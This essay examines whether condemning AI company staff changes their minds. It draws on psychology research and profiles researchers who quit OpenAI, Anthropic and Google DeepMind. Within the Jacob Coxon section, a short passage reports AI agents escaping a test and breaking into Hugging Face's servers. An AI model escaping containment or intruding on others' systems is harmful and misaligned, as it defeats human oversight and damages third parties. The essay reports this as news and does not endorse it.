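The argument that others would do the work anyway combines easily with other justifications. Sun described a typical line of thought, in which an Anthropic researcher worries about the harm but thinks that rivals would keep going without the company. She then thinks that she could at least help make the technology safer, and that she "might as well get my bag", meaning her share of the money. These three justifications don't fit together perfectly, because the first implies that her refusal would change nothing and the second implies that her presence changes something. But having three makes her harder to persuade, because a critic who refutes one still leaves her with two.

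### A stake in the future

Some people take jobs at frontier companies because they are afraid of ending up poor, in a "permanent underclass". According to the theory, people have only a few years left to build wealth before AI and robots can do all the work. After that, everyone will stay in their class. Owners of capital will have machines working for them, and the rest will live on welfare. Sun found that most economists and AI experts don't expect this, and that most people who mention it are partly joking. But Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old start-up founder, told her that many of his peers see this year as their "last chance to be a part of the innovation".

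Whether or not the idea of an underclass is a joke, it seems to affect careers. Sun told 80,000 Hours she had talked to many young workers who chose an AI company over other jobs specifically because of this fear. A friend doing a doctorate at Berkeley told her that about half of her cohort had decided to finish early to join AI companies, and that some had chosen their dissertation topics with those jobs in mind. Sun said independent writers and policy researchers had left for the companies too. These are one well-connected person's anecdotes, and high salaries would have attracted many of the same people anyway.

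This group may be the most willing to admit that the critics have a point. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Sun that someone may find it distasteful to make money from technology that could kill everyone but do it anyway, because "many people are just cogs in the machine". Someone who thinks like this may already feel ashamed. To change her choice, more shame would have to outweigh her fear for her family's future, and a critic who offers nothing in return is asking her to accept the future she fears for a principle.

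Many critics warn that AI will soon take most people's jobs. This can strengthen a researcher's financial motive, because if she believes them, she has more reason to want shares in the companies that will own the AI. Warnings that stress extinction have less of this effect, since shares would be worthless to her if she were dead, but people who hear these warnings may remember only that AI will be immensely powerful.

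Researchers who want a financial stake in their company can also have much more generous motives. Carlsmith decided to accept shares in Anthropic for the time being, despite the conflict of interest. He said he wanted to be able to give money away, but also mentioned his own freedom and security, helping his family and perhaps having children. In the discussion under his essay, an Anthropic employee said that the value of his shares hardly affected his judgement. He thought his social surroundings and his secure, prestigious job biased him more, though others doubted that he could tell.

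### Indifference to human control

A very small number of people in AI don't share the assumption that humans should stay in charge. Sun calls their views "successionist-lite" because they are relaxed about AI succeeding humanity. At one conference, a man told her that everyone there was worrying about what would happen to people after AGI, but he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running things. Another influential man told her on a walk that he was much more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year.

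Sun stresses that this isn't a common view inside the companies. Her interviewer suggested that such people might be posing, and Sun agreed that this was a fair point about much of the talk she hears. But if they mean it, accusing them of endangering human control won't shame them, because they don't think losing it would be wrong. A campaign aimed at career choices loses little by failing to persuade a handful of people unless they run something important, and Sun describes some of them as prominent and influential.

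### "Doomer" as an insult

AI researchers face condemnation for their work, but they also face social pressure in the opposite direction. "Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who thinks advanced AI will probably end in disaster, and people now use it for almost anyone who wants to slow AI down or regulate it. Sun has called it the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. She explains that the many factions there mostly agree that technological progress is good and has made people richer and freer, so a person who would hold it back because of a speculative danger looks timid and unambitious. People say that doomers would have stopped the Industrial Revolution and kept everyone farming.

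The label comes closer to meeting Link and Phelan's definition of stigma than "AI engineer" does, because some people who use it have power over those they apply it to. Sun names the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks among those who use it most freely, and founders who need investors' money have good reason to care what they think. She says they have also linked concern about AI safety with "woke" regulation in Washington, which makes it harder for Republicans to take up the issue.

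Some start-ups advertise their lack of scruples, which Sun calls vice signalling. Mechanize presents itself as the company that will automate all human labour, and Cluely has used the slogan "Cheat on everything". A moral accusation gives such a company free publicity. It also makes the work look daring to potential recruits, as the protests probably did for Palantir.

Sun thinks this matters most for young people's decisions, including whether to work on safety or capabilities. A former OpenAI employee made a similar complaint in a discussion with Elmore. He said the companies had made it cool to race ahead and uncool to say doing so might kill everyone, and that such pressure also works on people who think they are immune to it. Nobody has measured how many people have avoided safety research for fear of the label, and some of them would have chosen capabilities work anyway.

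"Doomer" is a weaker insult inside the frontier companies, where many people fit this definition. Technical safety research has money and a professional community, and some of the field's most respected scientists, such as Geoffrey Hinton, have warned loudly about the dangers. Most people who work on capabilities also want their models to behave as intended, partly because misbehaving models are hard to sell. Sun suspects that some executives pretend to care about safety because they couldn't otherwise recruit the best researchers. If so, those researchers already impose a small penalty on companies that seem careless. Complaints about the pace are not unusual in the industry either. In *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026), researchers said that the leading companies were too focused on racing and that safety was falling behind.

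A researcher risks little by expressing caution through technical safety research, ideally at a well-known company. She risks more by becoming a campaigner, a journalist or a policy adviser. Investors may call her a doomer. In journalism, Sun says, colleagues make fun of people who believe in existential risk and suspect them of spreading the companies' hype, and in Washington reporters have gone looking for policy staff with ties to effective altruism. The pay is also much lower. A researcher who accepts everything her critics say and gives up her job to join them may lose her old colleagues' respect without gaining much from her new ones.

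## Does condemnation change people's minds or harden them?

A researcher who hears that her work is morally wrong can change what she does, or she can find a reason to think her critic is mistaken. Psychologists have studied both reactions, but nobody has run a randomized experiment to test whether condemning an AI company's staff makes them leave. The best evidence comes from studies of prison staff, meat-eaters, young offenders and people negotiating in laboratory experiments. It is more useful for understanding how people react to blame than for estimating how many engineers would resign.

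### How people come to terms with condemned work

Many people in stigmatised jobs still think well of themselves. Ashforth and Kreiner, in *How can you do it?* (1999), argued that contempt from outsiders helps create a strong culture among colleagues, who then develop their own view of the work. They may attribute a better purpose to it, as the Livermore scientists did when they said that nuclear weapons prevent wars. They may also change the standard they judge it by, as an AI engineer might by considering a month of safety testing generous because a rival took a week.

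Another tactic is to focus on the parts of the job that nobody objects to. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, told a government hearing in 1954 that opposition to the hydrogen bomb had faded once physicists found a design that was "technically sweet". Colleagues also learn to value outsiders' opinions less than each other's.

For *Normalizing dirty work*, Ashforth, Kreiner and colleagues interviewed managers in 18 stigmatised occupations. The managers described promoting a shared ideology, surrounding staff with supportive people and confronting hostile members of the public. This suggests that a company can prepare its employees for criticism. But this kind of research gives no effect sizes and rarely includes people who found the stigma unbearable and left.

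The psychologist Albert Bandura studied a wider set of excuses, which he called moral disengagement. People avoid blaming themselves for harm they do by giving the act a worthy purpose or a mild name, comparing it with something worse, passing the responsibility to others, playing down the damage, or blaming the victims. Engineers at Volkswagen, for example, called the software that cheated emissions tests the "acoustic function", a name inherited from an Audi program for making diesel engines quieter.

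In 2005 Bandura and two colleagues published a survey of staff at maximum-security prisons in three southern American states. Staff who carried out executions showed the most moral disengagement, meaning they made the most excuses for doing harm, and those who looked after the prisoners and the families showed the least. We can't tell from the survey whether the job produced the excuses or whether people who already made them were more willing to do the job. A later meta-analysis of 27 studies of children and teenagers, by Gianluca Gini and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.28 between moral disengagement and aggression. The link is well replicated but modest, accounting for about 8 percent of the variation.

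Bandura's list also has a weakness when applied to arguments about AI, because a worthy purpose is sometimes a good reason. A researcher who says her work will cure diseases may be excusing herself or may be right, and we can't find out which by studying her psychology.

### Resenting the critic

In 2008 Benoît Monin, Pamela Sawyer and Matthew Marquez published four experiments on how people react to someone who refuses to do something on principle. In one, participants who had done a task with a racist slant disliked a person who had refused to do it, while people who had only watched did not. Those who had done the task seem to have expected the refuser to look down on them. The resentment disappeared when participants first wrote about a quality or value that was important to them, though this result comes from a single experiment.

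In early 2018, nine Google engineers refused on principle to build a security feature that the company needed for sensitive military contracts. Bloomberg reported that like-minded colleagues treated them as heroes. Monin's results suggest that an engineer who had already agreed to build the feature would have liked them less. A principled resignation may therefore fail to inspire the colleagues closest to the work, because they have the most reason to feel accused.

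Julia Minson and Monin found something similar in 2012 when they asked meat-eaters which words came to mind about vegetarians. Forty-seven percent offered at least one negative word, and the words were more negative among those who expected vegetarians to feel morally superior. In a second experiment, meat-eaters rated vegetarians lower after imagining how vegetarians would judge them, so critics can provoke resentment without saying anything. Researchers have now found resentment of people who refuse on principle using several tasks, although mostly in small samples and with ratings of the critic as the outcome.

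People also resist pressure because they dislike being told what to do. Jack Brehm named this reactance in 1966 and described it as an urge to win back a threatened freedom. In the mid-1990s, when American export law treated strong encryption software as a munition, programmers printed a working encryption program on T-shirts. This may have been partly reactance, but they also had serious arguments against the law, and reactance is often hard to tell from ordinary disagreement.

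Reactance is easier to see in small requests. Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual asked strangers in a French shopping centre for money for the bus. Ten percent gave some, compared with 47.5 percent of those who were also told they were free to refuse. Christopher Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis of 42 studies found that this reminder usually works, but less well when people don't have to act at once. Quitting a job usually takes months, so the reminder may help less there. Reactance research still gives reason to avoid wording like "Wake up and quit", Holly Elmore's advice to staff at AI companies.

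People can dislike a critic and still accept the criticism. In experiments that Alexander Czopp, Margo Monteith and Aimee Mark published in 2006, participants made stereotyped guesses about black people and a partner then confronted them. The participants felt worse about themselves and thought less of the partner, particularly if the confrontation was hostile. But they then made fewer stereotyped guesses than participants who weren't confronted, and hostile confrontations worked about as well as mild ones.

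This is the best experimental reason to doubt that harsh criticism only hardens people. An angry reply to an activist online shows that the researcher resents the activist, but the researcher may still ask to change teams a month later. However, participants sacrifice nothing by giving up a stereotype, and most already agreed that racial stereotypes were wrong. An AI researcher may disagree with her critic about whether her work is wrong, and she depends on that work for her income.

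### Can a norm defeat "someone else will"?

Many AI researchers answer criticism with the replacement argument, that someone else would do the work if they didn't. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, a 2017 economics working paper, reported that participants were more likely to act selfishly when another participant could take their place, but only if no social norm classed the act as immoral. This would be good news for people who want to stigmatise AI work, since establishing a norm against it would remove that defence.

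Bartling and Özdemir (2023) are more cautious in the published version, *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, concluding only that their data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm can limit the excuse.

A later experiment suggests the opposite. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman put five buyers and five sellers in an anonymous market where every trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. The early trades were lucrative, but by the end a buyer and a seller had only €0.20 to share. When each person could trade only one unit, 16 percent tried to make these last trades. When each could trade up to three, 32 percent did. When any one person could buy or sell as many units as the whole market would trade, so that refusing prevented no trades, 83 percent did.

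These people still thought the trades were wrong, but made them anyway. In a simpler version of the choice, 841 of 1,022 participants rated taking €1 instead of giving the donation as socially inappropriate, and participants disapproved of trading about equally in all three kinds of market. The result persisted when Ziegler and colleagues built markets entirely from people with middling moral concerns, so it didn't depend on a few greedy traders. When the experimenters told some traders that many people had traded in an earlier session, those traders became more active.

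The two findings are consistent if norms work only when someone can enforce them. Ziegler's traders were anonymous, so nobody could shun them. A frontier AI company's staff are easier to identify, so condemnation might restrain them more than private disapproval restrained the traders. But the unlimited market resembles hiring at a large company that can fill a junior engineer's post within weeks. It is a poorer model of hiring a star researcher, whose refusal might prevent or delay the work.

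In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) tested the excuse "if I don't, someone else might" on 2,369 people in Germany. Participants made choices such as whether to take a cheap flight from Munich to Paris or a more expensive train, and the experimenters carried out some of these choices as payments to the participant or donations to cut emissions. Reading that someone else might take the flight instead raised the share choosing it by 5.5 percentage points. The effect on choosing an ordinary T-shirt over an organic one was about the same size but less certain, and the excuse had no clear effect on choices between apples. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that the excuse has a small effect on ordinary consumers.

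A different excuse worked better. Participants who read that the plane would leave anyway and their seat might stay empty were 12.1 points more likely to fly. This resembles what a responsible insider believes, that the company will train its next model regardless and nobody as careful will take her place. If the comparison holds, critics who focus on the replacement argument may be attacking the weaker excuse.

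The replacement argument, that someone else will do it if I don't, is sometimes true. A norm can make people ashamed to use the argument even then. In a carbon-pricing experiment in his dissertation, Holzmann (2026) found extra harm that was more consistent with participants actually stepping in for one another than with their expecting to be replaced.

Doing something repeatedly may also wear down people's objections to it. In a 2013 experiment, Armin Falk and Nora Szech found that 45.9 percent of people would let a mouse die for €10 when deciding alone, compared with 75.9 percent in a market. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir replicated the main result but traced it to repetition, because people in the market had made the decision many times. Ziegler and colleagues controlled for repetition and still found that markets had some effect, so the role of markets remains disputed. The effect of repetition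 is another reason to think that a researcher is easier to persuade before she joins.

### Guilt, shame and a way back

Psychologists distinguish guilt, the feeling that one has done a bad thing, from shame, the feeling that one is a bad person. Guilt gives people something to put right, whereas shame makes them want to hide or blame somebody else.

June Tangney, Jeffrey Stuewig and Andres Martinez measured how prone 476 people in an American jail were to guilt and shame, and interviewed 332 of them a year after release. Those more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend. Proneness to shame made no overall difference, apparently because it had two opposite effects. Some people who felt ashamed blamed others, which was linked to more crime, but among those who didn't blame others, shame was linked to less crime. The study did not shame anyone, so it is only indirect evidence about condemnation.

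A 2015 meta-analysis by Colin Leach and Atilla Cidam covered 90 samples and more than 12,000 people. It found that shame is linked to constructive behaviour when people think they can repair what they did, and much less so when they think they can't. This matters for AI because some of the work is hard to undo. A researcher can't recall a model whose weights her company has published, but she can refuse the next project, move to work on safeguards or tell a regulator what she knows. A critic who mentions one of these options gives her a constructive way to act on her shame.

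In *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989), the criminologist John Braithwaite based a theory of punishment on a similar idea. He argued that shaming reduces crime when people who respect the offender condemn the act and then accept the offender back. If they treat the offender as a permanent outcast, he expected shaming to increase crime, because the offender will seek the company of other outcasts. Geoffrey Miller's proposal to ostracise AI workers and later offer them redemption includes both kinds of shaming. The proposal involves calling the people themselves evil, which Braithwaite advises against, and then asking them to trust that they can return.

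Australian researchers tested the theory in Canberra from 1995. Police randomly sent offenders who had admitted their crimes either to court or to a conference with their families and any victim. Young violent offenders who went to a conference committed 38 fewer offences a year per 100 offenders than those who went to court. Drink-drivers who went to a conference committed about 6 more, and there was no difference for young thieves. A 2013 review by Heather Strang and colleagues combined ten such trials, with nearly 1,900 offenders, and found that conferences reduced reoffending by about 0.16 standard deviations on average, a small effect.

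The results of conferences that condemn the act and welcome the person back have replicated reasonably well, but nobody has isolated the effect of the shaming, because a conference also includes an apology, a meeting with someone the offender has hurt and a plan for making amends. A study of working professionals is closer to the case of AI. Toni Makkai and Braithwaite followed Australian nursing homes after government inspections in the early 1990s. Homes improved most if their inspectors believed in firm disapproval followed by forgiveness, and did worst if the inspectors treated managers as bad people. The inspectors weren't randomly assigned, and unlike online critics, they could also impose penalties.

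A bigger obstacle to applying Braithwaite's theory to AI researchers is that most of them don't think they have done anything that needs forgiving, so an offer to take them back means little to them. The offenders in Canberra, by contrast, had admitted breaking the law, and nursing home managers could hardly argue that neglecting old people was good.

### Who is speaking?

People take criticism of their group better when it comes from a fellow member. Matthew Hornsey and colleagues showed this in 2002 by presenting Australians with the same criticisms of Australia, attributed to either an Australian or a foreigner. Other researchers have since found the effect in other groups. In a later experiment, foreigners who had lived in Australia for years were received no better than other foreigners. Listeners tolerated critics who seemed to care about the group, and they assumed that fellow Australians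 cared. An outside critic may therefore gain less than she expects from learning the technical details of AI.

The critic's standing can matter too. Kevin Munger used Twitter accounts he controlled to rebuke white men who had used a racist slur against other users. The men used the slur less after a rebuke from an apparently white man with many followers. Rebukes from accounts that appeared to belong to a black man, or to someone with few followers, had no clear effect. This conflicts with Czopp's experiments, in which the race of the person objecting made no difference. The results may differ because a Twitter user can ignore a stranger with 10 followers more easily than a laboratory participant can ignore the person she is talking to.

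These results suggest that criticism from a researcher's current colleagues is more likely to change her mind than criticism from other people. Her colleagues belong to her group, they understand the work and she can't avoid them. They can also show her that others in her position object, which matters if she would refuse the work if enough others did.

Former colleagues know as much as current ones, and nobody can accuse them of protecting their salaries. But someone who resigns on principle may provoke the resentment that Monin found, and those who remain may start to treat her as an outsider. She is probably most persuasive with friends who already have doubts. Experiments haven't established how long people continue to see a former colleague as an insider.

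A researcher whose father disapproves of her work can tell herself that he has misunderstood it, since families seldom know the technical details. But she is unlikely to suspect him of wanting to harm her or of seeking attention, and he will probably still love her if she stays. This combination of disapproval and continued love is close to what Braithwaite recommended. No study has measured how often a relative's disapproval leads someone to leave a technical job.

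Hostile strangers are the easiest critics for a researcher to dismiss, and they may not even be objecting to her work. Qureshi, summarising Jasmine Sun's interview for 80,000 Hours, attributes the public backlash against AI less to technical concerns than to distrust of concentrated corporate power. A safety researcher who reads abuse motivated by that distrust can reasonably conclude that it is meant for her employer. Strangers can still affect her indirectly, by worrying her family or making a future employer nervous.

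Colleagues who object often have good reasons to keep quiet. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined 30 whistleblowers in a range of industries, more than 90 percent of them insiders. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act were each present in 40 to 80 percent of the cases. Speaking out damaged the person's career in 43 to 57 percent of cases, and four of the 30 received death threats. The study covers only people who eventually spoke, so it leaves out those who stayed silent because of the same fears.

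A much-quoted figure about silence in AI deserves less confidence. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported a Movchan Agency survey in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. The headline mentions only safety, but the question covered any "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern, so an engineer who once felt it was too risky to challenge a colleague's doubtful accuracy figure would count. "AI workers" could also include many people who have never worked on a frontier model.

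Without the sample size and a description of how the agency found its respondents, we can't tell whether they were representative of staff at frontier companies, so we can't use the 82 percent figure to estimate how many frontier researchers hide worries about safety. Worried people may also have been more likely to answer, given that 72 percent of respondents supported a pause on AI capabilities.

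Among the reasons respondents gave, 42 percent feared that the industry would blacklist them, and 40 percent feared losing shares in their company. If those answers are at all typical, objectors face more pressure from inside the industry than the people they object to face from outside it. Older reporting gives some support to the idea that worry is common inside the companies. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, March 2024) described a report commissioned by the US government that found serious concern among staff at leading AI companies, though a report based on what some employees say can't show how many agree.

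Outside criticism also has less effect when researchers don't discuss their doubts at work. A researcher with doubts may think she is the only one, as at Livermore, and a few colleagues who admit theirs at lunch could change her mind more easily than a larger protest could.

### Threats and violence

Some hostility to AI companies has turned violent. On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were looking for a young woman who they suspected might have helped the accused, a man from Texas. Two days before the attack, she had phoned a hotel to ask for a late checkout for him. The accused returned to court in July, when the court scheduled a preliminary hearing and the public learned more about his mental health,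 according to ABC7's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). A court has yet to decide whether he did it, and one man's alleged crime is weak evidence about AI's critics in general.

Ordinary staff have faced threats too. In November 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices because it believed a man previously involved with the protest group Stop AI wanted to hurt them. The company advised people leaving the building to take off their badges and not to wear clothes with its logo.

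These employees hid as Erving Goffman's "discreditable" people do when they conceal a stigma, but they were hiding from danger and may have felt no shame. Nobody seems to have surveyed OpenAI's staff after either incident, so we don't know whether anyone left, asked to change jobs or became more loyal. A few public statements from executives wouldn't answer the question, because executives have good reason to sound determined.

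Violence has made some people stop their work, including Dario Ringach and some abortion providers, apparently without changing their minds about it. But AI companies can afford much better security than a university or a small clinic, at least for their executives.

Violence probably makes peaceful persuasion harder as well. In a 2018 experiment by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, people who read that anti-racist protesters had attacked white nationalists saw the protesters as less reasonable and supported them less. The readers were members of the public, and employees who feel personally threatened may react more strongly. After a firebombing, a company has good reason to keep strangers away from its staff, including those who only want to talk.

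## Why have researchers left frontier AI companies, and what have those who stayed done?

Many of the researchers who have left frontier AI companies over moral concerns already thought AI was dangerous when they joined. On 5 October 2026 New York Magazine published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. 虎嗅网's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese article about the interviews, points out that some of them took their jobs because of the danger and later lost trust in the companies and their leaders. Strangers who warn such researchers that AI could kill everyone are probably not telling them anything new.

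The reasons people give for resigning aren't entirely reliable. Most people have several, and someone who publishes a letter about her resignation usually wants to achieve something with it. If she was also tired or on bad terms with her manager, she will probably leave that out. But former colleagues read these letters too, and can contradict a badly wrong account.

### Fear of the technology

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make today's models possible, left Google at 75. He told The New York Times that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on Google, which he said had acted very responsibly. He had come to think that machines could overtake people much sooner than he used to expect. Part of him regretted his life's work, but he consoled himself with what he called the normal excuse, that somebody else would have done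 it if he hadn't.

Geoffrey Hinton, the most famous researcher to leave, was not protesting against his company, and when he left he still argued that someone else would have done his work if he hadn't. He also gave up less by leaving than most researchers would, since he was past retirement age and didn't need another job. He has spent much of his time since then warning about AI.

### Lost trust in the leaders

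Daniel Kokotajlo, who did governance research at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, first tried to change the company from inside. According to 虎嗅网, he told New York Magazine that OpenAI's leaders were good at listening to everyone, saying they agreed, and then doing nothing.

Kokotajlo also criticised the reasoning he kept hearing at AI companies that they should first gain power and credibility and then use them for good, for instance by pushing for sensible regulation. He called this moral debt. The company takes risks now and promises to make up for them later, but it can put off the good deeds for as long as it has a competitor.

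When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Refusing could have cost him about $2 million in shares, according to the Wikipedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. He kept the shares in the end, but he didn't know he would when he refused. He then co-founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies how AI may develop.

Several other safety researchers left OpenAI the same year. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he couldn't speak for all of them, but suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was close to building AGI and wasn't ready for the consequences. Jan Leike had co-led the Superalignment team, which studied how to get smarter-than-human AI to do what people intend. He said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and went to work for Anthropic. In a profile that The Decoder summarised, Sam Altman,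 OpenAI's chief executive, later explained the rift by saying that his "vibes" didn't fit well with much of traditional AI safety work.

Someone who has lost trust in one company's leaders may still trust a rival's. Jeff Wu, another member of the Superalignment team, also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, but has since left Anthropic too. He told New York Magazine that both companies concluded they should build more powerful AI, but justified it in different ways. By his account, OpenAI stressed the enormous benefits of AI and played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic stressed the risks and needed to believe that its competitors were evil.

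Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He did not say exactly why he was leaving, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He went on to study poetry. His letter could express disappointment with Anthropic, with himself or with people in general, so it is weak evidence about what the company did wrong.

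David Robinson had a more specific complaint about OpenAI, where he had worked for three and a half years. He had led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, and supervised the safety reports for 12 launches. In October 2026, he announced in The Atlantic that he had resigned, writing that OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then fixes them. He wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He also said the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable.

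Robinson wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants, Constantin reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). A well-run plant expects people to make mistakes and has enough safeguards to keep one mistake from causing a disaster. But Robinson and his colleagues were so busy with successive launches that they had little time to think about fundamental changes. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson, who had more official responsibility for safety at an AI company than most critics ever have, left believing that better rules alone wouldn't fix the culture.

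### Objections to what the company does with AI

Some people object to a particular product or customer more than to AI itself. Zoë Hitzig, who spent two years at OpenAI helping shape how it built and priced its models, resigned in February 2026 because the company had started showing advertisements in ChatGPT. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she doesn't think advertisements are wrong in themselves, since models are expensive to run. She feared the company would repeat Facebook's mistakes. People tell ChatGPT a great deal about themselves, and she warned that it could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands (CNN, 2026).

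Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI the following month, after it agreed to make its models available on the Pentagon's secure computer systems. Michigan Public (2026) reported that she resigned on "principle" because the company had announced the deal before properly defining limits on the military's use of AI. She was particularly worried about surveillance without a judge's approval and weapons that kill without a human decision. OpenAI told The Decoder that she handled hardware and operations and was not a researcher (*OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal*, 2026), though some headlines called her its robotics chief.

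OpenAI could have met either objection by changing one policy, as Google did when it gave up Project Maven. But Altman rejected the idea that staff should have a say over military operations. According to The Decoder, he told them they might approve of one strike and disapprove of another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." That answer gives an employee who cares mainly about military use little reason to stay and argue.

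### A better place to act

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, after more than six years there. He said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He later founded AVERI, an organisation that aims to audit AI companies' safety measures, because he thinks companies shouldn't assess their own safety. He could hardly have done this as an employee, since an auditor has to be independent of the company it checks.

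Pamela Mishkin, who led economic research at OpenAI, told New York Magazine that debates about AI safety tend to be about either bias in today's systems or human extinction, and leave out the economic upheaval that may come in between. She expects a painful transition and wants to make it gentler. At least one of the eight people interviewed thought research on unemployment would go better outside the companies.

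Researchers who leave because they think they can do more elsewhere are often the least angry with their old employers. Their departures may also matter less to the companies, which can carry on as before and sometimes gain a friendly contact at a think tank. But these departures show others who are considering leaving that there are jobs to go to. Sharma's poetry course is not much use as an example to researchers who need a salary.

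### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon's departure has had the most attention. *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026), which draws on a profile in The Wall Street Journal, describes him as a gifted mathematician who won two medals for Britain at the International Mathematical Olympiad. While at school, he read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about how AI could escape human control. After Cambridge he traded commodities for a while, then joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month programme for people new to AI research. He did pure capabilities research there, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, images and code.

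Coxon noticed when members of OpenAI's safety team began to leave, but it didn't alarm him. He assumed that governments would coordinate to slow AI down if they had to. In May 2026 he moved to Anthropic, partly because he thought it was more open about the risks.

He changed his mind over the following four months. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic soon reported similar incidents. In late August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation showing that the Hugging Face attack was worse than people had realised. Coxon was also frightened by the prospect of more capable models. Researchers still had to supply ideas and supervision, but he thought that a model one or two generations later might need only an instruction to do good research.

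He says the decisive moment was a conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the coming year. Some of those involved no longer expected governments to regulate AI in time, let alone cooperate internationally. He had believed that society would take the problem seriously as superintelligence approached, but he learned that the people building it didn't expect this.

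Coxon raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to a safety team, but decided against it because "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race." Kokotajlo, whom he knew from OpenAI, urged him to leave. On 8 September 2026 he messaged his colleagues that he feared human extinction, then explained on X, where he had fewer than 100 followers, why he had decided to leave.

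He wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped how much was at stake, while those at Anthropic had but were racing anyway because they thought nobody else would act responsibly. In a passage that NDTV quotes, he also asked researchers at the companies whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or demand different conditions. This was gentler than "Wake up and quit" and left them free to stay and object.

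His accusations are easy to overstate. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, not fake. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic sacrifice safety to beat its competitors, but thought a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares became his to keep, so he could say he no longer had anything to gain from the company's value, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

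Fortune pointed out that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023. But this time people still inside the company agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who had said that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence, began his reply to Coxon with "Jacob is correct here". He added that he thought the risk from current models was low, but that he was worried about AI that improves itself. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees at AI companies tended to be more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

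Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had access to similar information and agreed about the danger, but they disagreed about what a worried researcher should do. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Coxon thought this was a bad reason to take part.

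Their jobs may explain some of the difference. Hubinger and Marks work on making AI safer, while Coxon was making it more capable, so they can more easily believe that their work does some good. But safety researchers can also decide that their work isn't worth doing at a company racing to build more capable AI. Joe Benton, who had been on Coxon's Olympiad team and worked on safety at Anthropic, had quit a month earlier with a similar warning.

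Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether. He told New York Magazine that he had planned to stop taking part, resign and probably tell people, and that he had no idea what came after that.

### Did blame from outside play a part?

| Person | Left | Main reason given | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | Fear of the technology, and freedom to speak | Warns the public about AI |
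| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | Lost trust that OpenAI would be ready for AGI | Leads a forecasting nonprofit |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Lost trust in leaders' commitment to safety | Joined Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | A better place to act | Founded an auditing organisation |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Gap between values and actions | Studies poetry |
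| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | Explained her objections in The New York Times |
| Caitlin Kalinowski | OpenAI, March 2026 | Military use | Explained her objections on social media |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Fear of the technology, and lost trust | Left the industry |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, October 2026 | A careless culture | Called for much stricter safeguards |

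None of these people seems to have said that condemnation from outsiders influenced their decision. Coxon comes closest, because "complicit" is a word that critics of AI companies often use, and because Kokotajlo urged him to leave. But Kokotajlo was a friendly former colleague who understood the work, so their walk was closer to persuasion than to stigma. This fits the experiments on who can criticise a group successfully.

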